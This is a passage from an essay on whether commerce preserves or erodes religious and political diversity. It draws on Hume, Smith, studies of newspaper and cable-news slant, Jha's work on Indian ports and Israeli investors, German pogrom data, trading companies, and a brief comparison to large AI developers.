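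Defenders of markets make a strong case in reply that markets serve people with unusual values, as long as they can pay. A printer will print a dissenting hymn book that no state church would pay for. A halal butcher opens where enough Muslims live, and a religious school can open without the majority's approval. A vote usually gives everyone the policy that most people want, while a market can also serve the 5 per cent who want something else. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes at length, thought that competition makes sellers attend to other people's wishes with a care that otherwise "only love" achieves. A seller who has to find out what an unfamiliar community wants may also come to understand that community.

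The reply works best for goods that a household can buy and use by itself, and it depends on there being enough buyers. Suppose a religious school costs $1.5 million a year to run and charges $10,000 a pupil, so that it needs 150 pupils. If 40 per cent of the community's 400 children attend, the school has 160 pupils and survives. If 35 per cent attend, it has 140 and closes, although those pupils' parents were still willing to pay for it. The families of the other 20 may have left for a shorter journey or better science teaching, with no wish to shut the school. Hirsch wrote of a "tyranny of small decisions", in which separate choices add up to a result that the choosers would have avoided if they could have decided together.

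He also noticed that some goods are scarce because they depend on rank. Only a few people can have the best jobs, and competition for them intensifies as a society grows richer. A religious minority's school may teach the faith well and still lose pupils to the school whose graduates get those jobs. The Quakers Voltaire described lost their children in much the same way.

Other parts of a way of life are not for sale. Tocqueville described an American Sunday on which the whole nation's trade seemed to stop. No family can buy a day like that, because it exists only if the neighbours keep it too. Any shopkeeper, however, can profit by breaking the custom while his rivals stay shut. The custom was also hard on Jewish shopkeepers, who closed on Saturday for their own sabbath and lost a second day's trade on Sunday. When shops began to open on Sundays, it became easier for this minority to keep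 its sabbath, though harder for the majority to keep theirs.

Specialist goods can also outlast the convictions that created them. A kosher delicatessen may do well for decades after most of its customers have stopped keeping kosher. Someone who counted the shops would find as much diversity as before, even though most of the customers no longer held the values behind it.

### What evidence would tell them apart?

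A survey of attitudes can't show whether commerce makes strict believers more tolerant or just leaves fewer of them, because tolerance would rise either way. Suppose a town has 80 strict believers and 20 lax ones, and 30 per cent of the strict and 80 per cent of the lax would welcome a neighbour of another faith. That makes 40 tolerant people. After thirty years of trade there are 68. The town may still have 80 strict believers, 65 per cent of whom are now tolerant. Or it may have only 24 strict believers and 76 lax ones, with each group as tolerant as before. The town has kept its diversity only in the first case.

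A researcher therefore has to measure conviction separately from tolerance, and check whether people who remain strict become more tolerant as trade grows. Sacrifice is a better measure of conviction than a label or a purchase. A shopkeeper who closes on his holy day while his competitors stay open gives up money for his belief, whereas people can call themselves Methodists or buy kosher pickles out of habit. The researcher should also follow the children, since a faith can weaken from one generation to the next without any adult changing his mind, and measure how far apart the groups still are on matters such as marriage, duty and death. If the groups have converged while individuals within each group vary as much as ever, the town may still seem full of different opinions, but its communities no longer have different ways of life.

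Researchers also have to separate the effects of commerce from those of the law. Voltaire's Quakers lived with both busy trade and unequal laws, so we can't tell which of the two drew their children away. A better test would compare similar minorities in places with equally busy markets but different laws, and in places with similar laws that trade reached at different times. If children of minorities with equal rights leave the group about as often in busy ports as in quiet inland towns, the critics are wrong about the effect that matters most here. If they leave more often in the ports, the critics have a case, though the researcher would still have to find out how many had simply heard another view and preferred it.

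## Does competition for followers make preachers milder or more extreme?

A merchant at the Royal Exchange sold cloth or credit and practised his religion outside work, but a preacher who lives on his congregation's gifts sells beliefs. To some extent, so does anyone who sells newspapers or answers to moral questions. The philosopher David Hume and his friend Adam Smith disagreed about whether competition makes such sellers milder or more extreme.

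### Who should pay the clergy?

Hume accepted that the state should leave most trades to their customers, whose money encourages tradesmen to improve. In his *History of England* he made an exception for the clergy, because he thought their diligence did harm. A preacher who depends on gifts must stop his hearers from leaving for a rival, so he will "inspire them with the most violent abhorrence of all other sects". He will also teach whatever suits their passions and keep adding novelties. Hume therefore wanted the state to pay the clergy fixed salaries and so "bribe their indolence". Oslington, in *Adam Smith's Economics of the Church*, points out that the bribe works only if the clergy have nothing more to gain by working harder. Hume himself cited a case where it failed, that of the Catholic priests who drew state support and could still enrich themselves from the faithful.

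Adam Smith, in *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, the fifth book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), quoted Hume at length and agreed that clergy who live on gifts work harder. He compared the begging friars to light troops who get "no plunder, no pay", and observed that England's Dissenting ministers had grown learned on their endowments and lost popularity to the Methodists. But he thought an idle church was dangerous too. When a livelier sect attacks it, its clergy no longer know how to win over a crowd, so they ask the government to persecute their rivals. He also argued that a sect usually wins its state salary by backing the victorious side in a political struggle, not because the state wants to calm its clergy, and that its first demand is generally that the state silence its opponents.

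Smith argued that if no political party had ever sided with a sect, the government would have treated all sects alike, people would have chosen their own priests, and sects would have multiplied until almost every congregation was its own sect. Every teacher would try hard to gain followers, but with so many competing, none would gain very many. He argued that zeal is dangerous where the law tolerates only one sect, or where "two or three great sects" divide a society and the teachers of each act together. Among hundreds or thousands of sects, none would be large enough to disturb the peace. Teachers with more opponents than friends would also have to learn moderation, and the concessions that sects made to one another might in time reduce most of their doctrines to a "pure and rational religion".

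Smith claimed that small sects are harmless, that they become milder, and that they converge. He was surest of the first. He wrote that numerous small sects would do little damage even if they never became good-tempered, provided the government left them alone and made them leave one another alone. His evidence for the second was hearsay that people in Pennsylvania, where the law favoured no sect, were good-tempered about religion. Convergence would count as a failure on the test of distinctness, because several hundred sects that had made concessions until they all held the same rational religion would no longer have distinct outlooks.

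Smith also saw that small sects could be harsh. When a poor man moves to a great city, nobody notices him until he joins a sect. Its members then watch his conduct and expel him if he strays, and he loses the only standing he has. Smith found the morals of such sects "disagreeably rigorous and unsocial". He wanted the state to soften them by requiring the study of science for entry to the professions and by giving freedom to theatre, music and dancing. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Religion* (2020) highlights another passage, where he calls pastors elected by their parishioners the "most factious and fanatical" of the clergy. Smith evidently accepted much of Hume's account of what a preacher does to please his hearers. Oslington concludes that the very large number of sects is essential to Smith and Hume's disagreement. Hume died the year Smith's book came out, and he does not discuss the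 point in his surviving letters.

Voltaire had made a similar remark in 1733, directly after his scene at the Exchange. He wrote that if England allowed only one religion, its government might become arbitrary, and if it had two, people would cut each other's throats, but it had so many that they lived in peace. England at the time fit this rule badly, because it had one enormous established Church and a scattering of tiny sects. That was close to the arrangement Smith feared, so the peace must have owed a good deal to the law.

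### How many followers does a preacher need?

Whether competition makes preachers milder or more extreme depends heavily on how large a following a preacher needs to make a living, which neither Hume nor Smith asked. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, there are ten faiths of 100 households each. In every faith, 60 per cent of households will support a mild preacher, and the mild preachers share these 600 households equally. A preacher who instead flatters one faith and abuses the other nine wins 80 per cent of that faith's households and no others. The last row of the table shows the same town with two faiths of 500 households each.

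| Town | Preachers | Households each, if all are mild | Households for one who inflames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of 100 | 1 | 600 | 80 |
| Ten groups of 100 | 2 | 300 | 80 |
| Ten groups of 100 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Two groups of 500 | 2 | 300 | 400 |

A preacher who needs half the town's 1,000 households to cover his costs has to be mild, because abusing the neighbours would attract only 80. He also has to be the only preacher in town, because the 600 households that would follow a mild preacher can't support two. A preacher who needs only 5 per cent of the town, or 50 households, could survive either way, but he does better by staying mild while he has few rivals. Seven mild preachers would have about 86 households each. With an eighth, each would have only 75, so a preacher could gain followers by starting to abuse the neighbours.

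In the town of two faiths, however, competition makes preachers more extreme. Two mild preachers would have 300 households each, but either can get 400 by taking a side, and the other then does best by taking the opposite side. This is Voltaire's case of two religions. A dominant faith is bad for minorities even when there is only one preacher. If 800 of the 1,000 households belong to it, the preacher gets 640 by abusing everyone else and 600 by being mild, so his need for a large audience no longer protects minorities.

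The difficulty of switching preachers protects whoever is already established. If an angry newcomer could win 80 households but half of them don't switch, he gets 40 and fails, and the town stays mild. But suppose the single mild preacher, with his 600 households, takes up a cause and begins to abuse nine of the ten groups. If leaving is easy, he loses 540 households and is ruined. If only a tenth of the offended households leave, he loses 54, keeps 546 and can go on preaching.

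On these numbers, Hume is right about how preachers behave in a crowded market, and Smith is right that a preacher with 80 households can't do much harm alone. But it doesn't follow that crowding makes preachers gentler, as Smith hoped. That would happen only if small sects needed something from one another, such as respect or an ally against a larger sect, and the preachers in this town need nothing from households that will never support them.

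### How American newspapers left their parties

Newspapers allow a better test than churches, because directories compiled for advertisers recorded each American paper's party, circulation and advertising rates. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) used such directories to classify the dailies of 152 large cities. In 1870, 11 per cent called themselves independent. By 1920, 62 per cent did, or 40 per cent excluding those that called themselves independent-Republican or independent-Democratic.

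The language also became milder, though party papers did not become much more willing to embarrass their party. In an archive made up mostly of small-town papers, "slander" and related words appeared about a twelfth as often as the word "January" in the 1850s, and a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. The researchers also compared coverage of two scandals that damaged Republican administrations. In September 1872 the *New York Sun* revealed that a congressman had been placing railway-construction shares with leading politicians. Of the eight pro-government Republican papers in the sample, four did not report the incriminating letter that month and the rest reported it about two weeks late. They filled their coverage with words such as "lie". When the Teapot Dome scandal over leases of naval oil reserves began in 1922, hardly any paper used such language, but the Republican papers in Albany,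 Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks.

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a model of an editor who holds a story that would hurt his party. Printing it brings in *C* extra readers, each worth the advertising revenue *a* minus the cost of a copy *c*. Suppressing it brings a bribe, a favour or just private satisfaction, worth *r* for each unit of damage *d* that the party avoids. The editor prints the story if *C*(*a* − *c*) is greater than *rd*. If the story would attract 5,000 readers worth a cent each, printing it earns him $50, so he suppresses it in return for a favour worth $80. In a city where it would attract 20,000 readers, printing it earns him $200, so he prints it. The argument depends on the value of the party's favour growing more slowly than the audience, as the researchers acknowledge, and a party might well pay more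 to control a paper that more voters read.

The evidence from cities partly fits the model. Independent papers gained circulation fastest where the population grew fastest, and city growth predicts about a third of the rise in independent papers' share of circulation. Over the same years, printing costs fell and advertising and competition increased, and the researchers say they cannot tell which of these mattered most.

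Between 1870 and 1920, readers also became less likely to have a choice between two openly opposed papers. Among large cities with a daily paper, the share with both a Democratic and a Republican one fell from about 65 to 21 per cent, while the share with only independent papers rose from 4 to 32 per cent. Some of those independents still leaned towards a party, but readers were more likely to have a moderate paper in 1920 than in 1870. The figures leave out foreign-language papers and those of the Socialist, Labor and Populist parties, which are the first papers one would check to see how minorities fared.

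Petrova (2009), in *Newspapers and Parties*, tested the role of advertising more directly, with data on 7,319 newspapers from 1880 to 1885. Where advertising was more profitable by one standard deviation, a paper was between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent. Prosperous towns may simply have wanted independent papers, so Petrova also studied Massachusetts, where some towns had restricted posters after an uproar over a patent-medicine advertisement painted on a rock near Niagara Falls. A ban on posters makes newspaper space more valuable for reasons unrelated to readers' politics, while a ban on handing out papers and leaflets makes it less valuable. Estimates based on these rules also link more profitable advertising to independence, but at 44 to 73 percentage points they are too large to take literally. The journal version, Petrova (2011), adds evidence from the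 timing of major changes in advertising rates.

Among the weeklies, however, which made up about 90 per cent of the papers, the independent ones had smaller circulations than the partisan ones. Advertising therefore did not always work by rewarding a large audience. Petrova suggests that the independent weeklies filled a gap left by the party papers, or that their editors used the advertising money to print what they liked. In the second case, the editors were more like a preacher who can live on 5 per cent of the town than one who needs half of it, and they used their freedom to leave a party. So a preacher who needs only a small audience can be extreme, but doesn't have to be.

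Political patronage could also outweigh advertising revenue. County capitals had higher advertising rates than other towns in their counties but fewer independent papers, because local governments there could reward loyal editors with printing contracts. New papers were also more likely to be partisan if they started in a presidential election year. During these years, 280 papers left a party and 259 joined one.

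### Do readers or owners decide?

A modern owner with strong convictions might run his newspaper as a mission. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, looked for signs of this in 429 American dailies. They first found phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then measured whether each paper's news stories sounded more like Republicans or Democrats.

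The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20 per cent of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained about 4 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and papers with the same owner differed in slant according to where they were sold. To check that the papers had not shaped their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local churchgoing, which predicts how people vote and which a newspaper is unlikely to change. The relationship held. They also estimated, without much precision, that a paper would lose about 18 per cent of its variable profit if its owner moved it one standard deviation from its most profitable slant to serve a mission.

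This is the best evidence here that the need to sell restrains owners from pushing their own views, but most of the variation in slant remains unexplained. The measure also averages a year's coverage of every subject, so it could miss an owner's influence on a single issue. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite other research in which papers whose parent companies stood to gain from a 1996 telecommunications law covered it more favourably. Papers that follow their readers also aren't necessarily neutral. Nearly all these papers had no local competitor, and a paper that suits a conservative county will annoy the liberals who live there. Such papers preserve a range of views across the country, but the political minority in each town reads news written in the majority's political language.

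Cable television went in the opposite direction from the nineteenth-century press. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, measured the effect of partisan channels by using differences in channel numbers. Local cable companies assign these largely according to when they added a channel and which numbers were free, and people watch channels with low numbers more. A typical difference in Fox News's position led people to watch it for about 2.5 extra minutes a week, which raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers it drew in. Martin and Yurukoglu then modelled how people choose channels that suit their views and how the channels change those views. In the model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008, as its audience grew and it moved to the right. Cable news could account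 for about two thirds of the increase in public polarisation, although that increase was fairly small.

MSNBC's history resembles the town with two faiths. In the early 2000s its language was close to CNN's, but around 2006, with Fox News already established on the right, it adopted a more liberal strategy. A national channel can survive on a small fraction of the country's viewers, whereas a city newspaper has to pay for printing presses and so needs a large share of its city's readers. Fox News is harder to explain this way, because Martin and Yurukoglu found that a much more centrist slant would have attracted the most viewers. Its owners may have given up some audience for influence, or devoted viewers may have been worth more to the channel than casual ones, since cable companies pay fees for channels that their subscribers would miss. We can't tell from the study whether commerce or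 a mission kept the channel on the right.

Viewers' response to channel numbers also shows how little it takes to hold an audience. Pressing a few more buttons takes a viewer almost no effort, but it was enough to change what people watched and how some of them voted.

### Three large AI developers

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest AI models available to the public. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. This fits Smith's case of two or three great sects. Each company also has more discipline than any church he knew, because changing its model changes the advice that all of that model's users receive.

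The three companies look more like big-city newspapers in the size of audience they need. Training a leading model is very expensive, so each company needs customers of many faiths and parties. In the town of ten groups, three mild preachers would have 200 households each, and any of them who took a side would fall to 80. The companies likewise have a strong commercial reason to avoid offence, as long as they want money more than influence and their users do not divide into two hostile camps. This incentive also depends on users being able to leave easily, which becomes harder once an assistant has years of their conversations and access to their accounts.

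A small developer can retrain an open-weight model for a tiny fraction of what the original cost, and can stay in business with far less than 5 per cent of the public as users. Such a developer could serve a faith too small for the large companies to notice, but could also win followers as Hume's preacher does, by stirring up hatred of other sects.

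## Were trading towns and companies more tolerant than missions?

The eighteenth-century writers were mostly describing merchants who sold ordinary goods, not preachers or editors. Economists have since tested the writers' claim by asking whether towns with a long history of trade had less religious violence than other towns. Comparing merchants with missionaries is harder because they often arrived on the same ships, but in a few places a government or a company had to choose between them.

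### Hindus and Muslims in India's medieval ports

In 1026 Mahmud of Ghazni, a Muslim ruler from Afghanistan, sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath on India's west coast. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz to encourage him to settle in the neighbouring port. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) treats this as part of a wider pattern. Muslims dominated shipping between India and the Middle East from about the eighth century to the seventeenth, and the ports where they traded stayed unusually peaceful long after that trade ended.

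Jha used travellers' accounts, a Mughal census and colonial gazetteers to identify 59 ports that had traded overseas before the eighteenth century without European involvement. He matched them to a record of riots compiled from newspapers and official reports. Between 1850 and 1950, 10 per cent of these ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot, compared with 42 per cent of other towns. After adjusting for geography and political history, he estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have any. From 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone to riots. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than similar towns, conditions usually associated with more violence.

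The trade could still have been a result of tolerance, as it may have been at the Royal Exchange, if Muslim merchants chose towns where Hindus already welcomed strangers. Jha therefore needed a reason for towns to become ports that was unrelated to how tolerant their residents were. He used natural inlets, where monsoon storms forced medieval ships to shelter. Silt has since moved the coastline, so he used ponds and streams near the modern coast to work out where the inlets had been. About 81 per cent of the medieval ports lay within 10 kilometres of an inlet. He then estimated the effect of trade using only the differences in port location that the inlets explain, and the ports still had much less violence.

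The method assumes that inlets affected religious relations only through medieval trade. Jha supports this by showing that inlets don't predict where colonial ports grew up, but a sheltered coast could still have affected those relations in other ways. The unadjusted figures are also less striking among towns with natural harbours, where nine of the 53 that never became medieval ports had a riot, compared with six of the 59 that did. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the case depends a good deal on the statistical adjustments. Jha also warns that officials and newspapers missed riots in obscure towns, including many old ports, so his main estimates use the 248 towns with complete records.

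Trade by itself did not bring peace. Towns on India's inland trade routes were more likely to have riots, and modern overseas ports were no more peaceful than other towns. Towns where the Mughals had minted coins had been rich, but they were nearly twice as prone to riots.

### Why the two groups had to need each other

Jha explains these differences by asking who gains from an attack. A Hindu cloth merchant who attacks a Muslim cloth merchant can take his goods and frighten a competitor out of town. If he attacks the Muslim shipper who carries his cloth to Arabia, he loses his route to market. Violence is therefore more tempting between competing groups than between complementary ones, which make each other's work more valuable.

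Complementary work protects a minority only if the majority can't copy it or seize it. The pilgrimage to Mecca had created the world's largest textile market, and non-Muslims could not enter it. Hindu merchants could take over an overland route in short stages, but not a sea voyage. The profits also had to be shared. Any Muslim could join the pilgrimage trade, and competition among Muslim shippers kept down the prices they charged Hindus. The Chinese in Indonesia also provided services that their neighbours needed, but they became a target because they were a small group with high profits. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, a summary of Jha's argument, adds that the weaker group must be able to make a credible threat to leave or stop work. Montesquieu had made a similar point about merchants who could move their wealth across a border.

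Surat and Ahmadabad, which are less than 140 miles apart and have similar proportions of Muslims, illustrate the contrast. Surat was a port for pilgrims to Mecca. Ahmadabad was a capital city, where Hindu and Muslim weavers competed for the same wealthy patrons. Each caste or religious group there lived in its own walled enclosure and barred the gates at night. During the riots of 2002, more than 324 people died in Ahmadabad, while Surat became known as an "oasis of peace". But Surat also had deadly riots in 1992, mostly in new industrial districts outside the old city.

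The ports do well on the test of distinctness. Each group prospered by doing what the other could not, so both had an interest in staying different. Commerce therefore helped to preserve two ways of life, but it also made life harder for people who might have wanted to leave one. Craftsmen often took apprentices only from their own group. In many ports, Hindus who sailed overseas risked expulsion from their caste. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community descended partly from Hindu converts, still have a religious leader who influences what work they do. Jha quotes a man whose brother ran a failing hardware shop in Mombasa and asked this leader for permission to sell food instead. The leader refused, and the brother obeyed.

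### Jews in German towns

In Germany, commerce often failed to protect Jews. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2011) used histories of Jewish settlement to identify 293 places with a Jewish community at the time, and found recorded pogroms in 214 of them. Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were rare, but they were roughly six times as common in towns that had killed their Jews during the plague as in those that had not. The towns with plague pogroms also gave more votes to the Nazi Party and later had higher deportation rates. Many of them had no Jewish inhabitants for centuries in between, so the hatred lasted without contact or economic gain to sustain it.

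The published version of *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) reports that the link was significantly weaker in members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns, and in southern cities that were more open to trade. According to Slate, medieval and modern pogroms in the Hanseatic cities were almost uncorrelated.

This does not establish that trade made cities more tolerant. Low persistence means that a city's behaviour in 1349 no longer predicted its behaviour in the 1920s, which could happen because violent cities became gentler or because gentle cities became violent. Persistence was also weaker in cities that grew quickly after 1750, so newcomers may have diluted the local tradition without trade changing anyone's attitudes. The study also has nothing like Jha's inlets to explain why some cities traded more. If newcomers did dilute the tradition, commerce weakened hatred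 in the way its critics say it weakens religion, by disrupting how parents and neighbours pass things on.

Being useful did not save the Jews of Strasbourg either, many of whom lent money. The city council tried to protect them, but its opponents deposed it, and the next council burned them on St Valentine's Day in 1349. Their debtors no longer had to repay. In Jha's terms, a lender provides a service that others need, but his wealth is easy to seize because killing him can cancel the debt.

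Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, used data on more than 1,000 German cities over 600 years to study what happened when Jewish moneylenders gained Christian competitors. Jews had an advantage in moneylending because the Catholic Church banned lending at interest and because Jews were more literate. They lost that advantage in regions that turned Protestant after 1517. Persecutions and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, and the change was greater in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders.

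Martin Luther published a vicious tract against the Jews in 1543, but Protestant preaching alone doesn't easily explain why towns with Jewish lenders changed more, since his followers also preached in towns without them. Perhaps people who owed Jews money were more receptive to sermons against them. Because the comparison is relative, part of the gap could also come from Catholic areas becoming calmer. Even so, the finding fits Jha's well despite the very different settings. Commerce protected a minority when the majority needed its work and could not take it over, but once the majority could do the same work, having a successful business made the minority less safe.

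### Merchants and missionaries in the same place

Portuguese traders reached Japan in the 1540s, and the Jesuit missionary Francis Xavier followed in 1549. Some Japanese lords welcomed priests partly to attract the ships, and the Jesuits financed their work by investing in the silk trade. Japan's rulers came to see Christians as a threat, and in 1587 Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered the missionaries out but told the merchants they could stay. By the early seventeenth century Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians. After a largely Christian rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, the government expelled the Portuguese. It continued to trade with the Dutch East India Company, whose merchants were willing to do business without preaching. From 1641 it confined them to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, where the Dutch remained for more than two centuries.

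Much as *doux commerce* predicts, the Dutch gave up on converting the Japanese so that they could keep trading with them. To please Japan's rulers, they also sent a ship to bombard the Shimabara rebels, and they went on trading while the government tortured Japanese Christians into giving up their faith. The missionaries had been much less tolerant, and some had encouraged converts to destroy Buddhist temples. Yet the missionaries added a religion to Japan that some families practised in secret until the nineteenth century, while the merchants did nothing to protect it.

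The English East India Company made a similar choice for itself in India. It usually refused missionaries permission to work in its territory because it feared that preaching would anger its Hindu and Muslim subjects and soldiers. The Baptist William Carey arrived in Bengal without a licence in 1793 and later moved to Serampore, a Danish settlement that the Company did not control. The policy had exceptions, especially in the south, where officials cooperated with some German missionaries. The Company also took over managing Hindu temples and collected taxes from pilgrims. In 1813 evangelicals in Parliament made it admit missionaries as a condition of renewing its charter.

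Here a commercial body protected local religion from missionaries for decades. But the Company neglected other needs of its subjects. During the Bengal famine of 1770, which killed millions by most estimates, it kept collecting the land tax. It also allowed widows to be burned on their husbands' funeral pyres, with some regulation, until 1829. Carey and other missionaries campaigned against the practice, as did the Hindu reformer Rammohun Roy. A widow who wanted to live got more help from the missionaries than from the Company, which, by leaving the custom alone, in effect sided with the people who enforced it.

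### Banda, Ceylon and the slave trade

The Dutch company that stayed so quiet in Japan behaved very differently in the Banda Islands, then the world's main source of nutmeg. The islanders had signed contracts to sell only to the Dutch but went on selling to others. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the company's governor-general, conquered the islands. His soldiers killed or enslaved many of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants and drove others to flee or starve. Perhaps 1,000 remained. The company then gave the groves to Dutch planters, who used slaves to work them. Because the company could seize the trees and have other people pick the fruit, Coen could decide he didn't need the Bandanese even if he didn't hate their religion.

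The company wasn't always indifferent to religion, either. On the coast of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, it drove out the Portuguese by 1658, banned Catholic priests and reserved many official posts for members of the Dutch Reformed Church. It suspected local Catholics of loyalty to Portugal. Yet in the 1750s it lent a ship to help bring Buddhist monks from Siam to revive Buddhism in the inland kingdom of Kandy, whose king it wanted to please, and in Japan it hid its own faith. Commercial and political advantage explains most of this, but not all. At the Cape of Good Hope the company refused Lutherans public worship until 1780, though they threatened no one, which looks more like ordinary favouritism towards its own church.

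The Atlantic slave trade was commerce on a far larger scale. Ships took about 12.5 million Africans from the coast, and nearly 2 million died at sea. Many more died during capture and on the march to the ports. Necrometrics, a collection of historical death tolls by the librarian Matthew White, puts the lowest conceivable death toll for the Atlantic trade at 6 million and cites another estimate of nearly 14 million. Catholics, Calvinists and Anglicans all bought captives from African rulers whose religions they despised. Although many clergy defended slavery as a way to save souls, and an Anglican missionary society owned a slave plantation in Barbados, the trade existed because it was profitable.

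### Has zealotry killed more people than greed?

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and co-authors (2026) tried to count the deaths caused by fanatical and non-fanatical actors, out of concern about what fanatics might do with advanced AI. They define fanaticism by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They classified episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 500,000 deaths, 253 million in total. Fanatical actors accounted for 174 million of these deaths (69 per cent) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 per cent). About 15 per cent fell outside both groups. They count eight of the ten worst atrocities as driven largely by fanaticism, including the Holocaust and the killings under Stalin and Mao. The exceptions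 are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo.

These totals depend heavily on which deaths the essay counts. It leaves out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which it estimates killed more than 15 million people each, mainly because most of those deaths came before 1800. It also excludes unintended famines, which removes 25 to 30 million deaths in British India, where officials' faith in free markets made droughts worse, but also about 30 million deaths from Mao's Great Leap Forward. The table adds these groups back one at a time, using the essay's estimates, and counts the slave trades and the Indian famines as non-fanatical.

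| Deaths included | Total (millions) | Fanatical | Non-fanatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 253 | 69% | 16% |
| Plus both slave trades | 283 | 61% | 25% |
| Plus famines in British India | 311 | 56% | 31% |
| Plus the Great Leap Forward | 341 | 60% | 29% |

Fanaticism still accounts for more than half the deaths in every row, though the gap narrows considerably. The table unfairly includes the slave trades from before 1800 but not the religious wars of the same centuries. A complete count would need much earlier figures, and these are poor. *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology* criticizes popular rankings for including events before the nineteenth century that lack good sources for numbers. That is a reasonable argument for starting in 1800, but the choice still matters, because GiveWell, which evaluates charities, found that the thirteenth and seventeenth centuries may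 have been at least as bloody as the twentieth in proportion to population. Nearly all of the thirteenth-century toll comes from estimates for Genghis Khan's conquests. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reader cited these conquests as atrocities that needed little ideology. One of the authors replied that Genghis may have believed heaven had chosen him to rule. The reader found this weak, because the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant, and blamed the killing on an imbalance of power.

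"Greed" is an incomplete explanation for the atrocities in the Congo. Leopold held the territory as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908, and his agents took hostages and cut off hands to make villagers collect rubber. The word fairly describes his motive, although Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that colonial racism contributed. But the villagers could not refuse to sell, so Voltaire's merchants would hardly have recognised this as trade. Leopold had also won international support by promising to end slavery and spread civilisation, so a supposed mission helped create the opportunity for greed. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, models this combination with killers who want territory and are further motivated by a sense of "us" and "them". In data from 1800 to 2020, religion was more strongly associated with atrocities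 than ethnicity was.

The tally has a more basic limitation when used to compare merchants with missionaries. The definition of fanaticism includes willingness to use violence, so it isn't surprising that fanatics are violent. Most of their victims died under totalitarian governments, which are a poor guide to a Baptist mission in Bengal. The non-fanatical group is just as mixed, since it includes the First World War, which was not fought to serve customers. The figures are good evidence that zealots with armies are extremely dangerous, but much weaker evidence about whether a company is safer than a peaceful group with strong beliefs.

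Some of the people who did most to stop commercial atrocities held strong beliefs of this kind. Nine of the twelve founders of the British committee against the slave trade, formed in 1787, were Quakers. Protestant missionaries photographed mutilated villagers in the Congo and gave the evidence to E. D. Morel, a former shipping clerk who had noticed that ships came back from the Congo full of rubber but went out carrying mainly guns and ammunition. These campaigners were certain they were right and wanted the law to impose their view on merchants who disagreed. The merchants' willingness to deal with people of any religion protected a Quaker or a Jew who came to the Exchange to trade. But it did not protect people they could sell, because a merchant can be indifferent to what people believe without thinking he owes them anything.

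## Does taking part in markets change what people value?

The history of ports and trading companies shows how merchants behaved, but seldom whether trade changed them. Calm people may have been more likely to become merchants, or merchants may have stayed calm only while it was profitable. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by randomly choosing who takes part in a market and measuring what those people want.

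### Shares and votes in Israel

Saumitra Jha, who studied India's medieval ports, later tested the idea on a present-day conflict. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly selected 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish voters and offered them shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 were offered nothing. Most of the shares tracked Israeli or Palestinian companies and stock indices. Each week the owners could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they entered no decision. The researchers sent no political messages and asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys. At the end, they asked the investors what the study could teach, and only one mentioned the elections.

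The left and right in Israeli politics divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. Among participants offered shares, 30.9 per cent voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks, compared with 24.8 per cent of those not offered shares. For right-wing parties, the figures were 31.2 and 35.8 per cent. The group offered shares includes the roughly one-fifth who never took them up. After adjusting for earlier votes and other characteristics, the left's gain is still about 6 points and the right's loss is about 4, though chance could more easily explain the right's loss. Among the 943 participants who answered another survey a year later, those who had been offered shares were still about 5 points more likely to favour the left.

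The investors don't seem to have voted to protect their shares, because the roughly one third who had to cash in before the election shifted their votes at least as much as those who still held shares. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people more aware of what the conflict was costing the country. The investors expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy, but not for their own finances, and they became more willing to accept concessions such as dividing Jerusalem. Israeli shares had about the same effect as Palestinian ones, so the change looks more like interest displacing passion and probably didn't come from learning about the other side, as Montesquieu's explanation would require.

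It is less clear that the investors became more tolerant of Arabs. Jha and Shayo asked whether they would accept Israel's Arab citizens in politics, business and social life. The investors gave friendlier answers on all three, but only the difference on politics, measured by a question about Arab parties joining a government, was larger than chance would easily explain. A voter can decide that peace is worthwhile without thinking any better of the people on the other side.

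The results for religious voters are more encouraging for pluralism. Religious and ultra-Orthodox participants hardly changed which parties they voted for, but their attitudes to peace concessions moved about as much as those of secular participants. This roughly fits the hope that commerce makes strict believers more accommodating without weakening their allegiances. But votes are a crude measure of conviction, and people can support giving up territory without respecting another faith.

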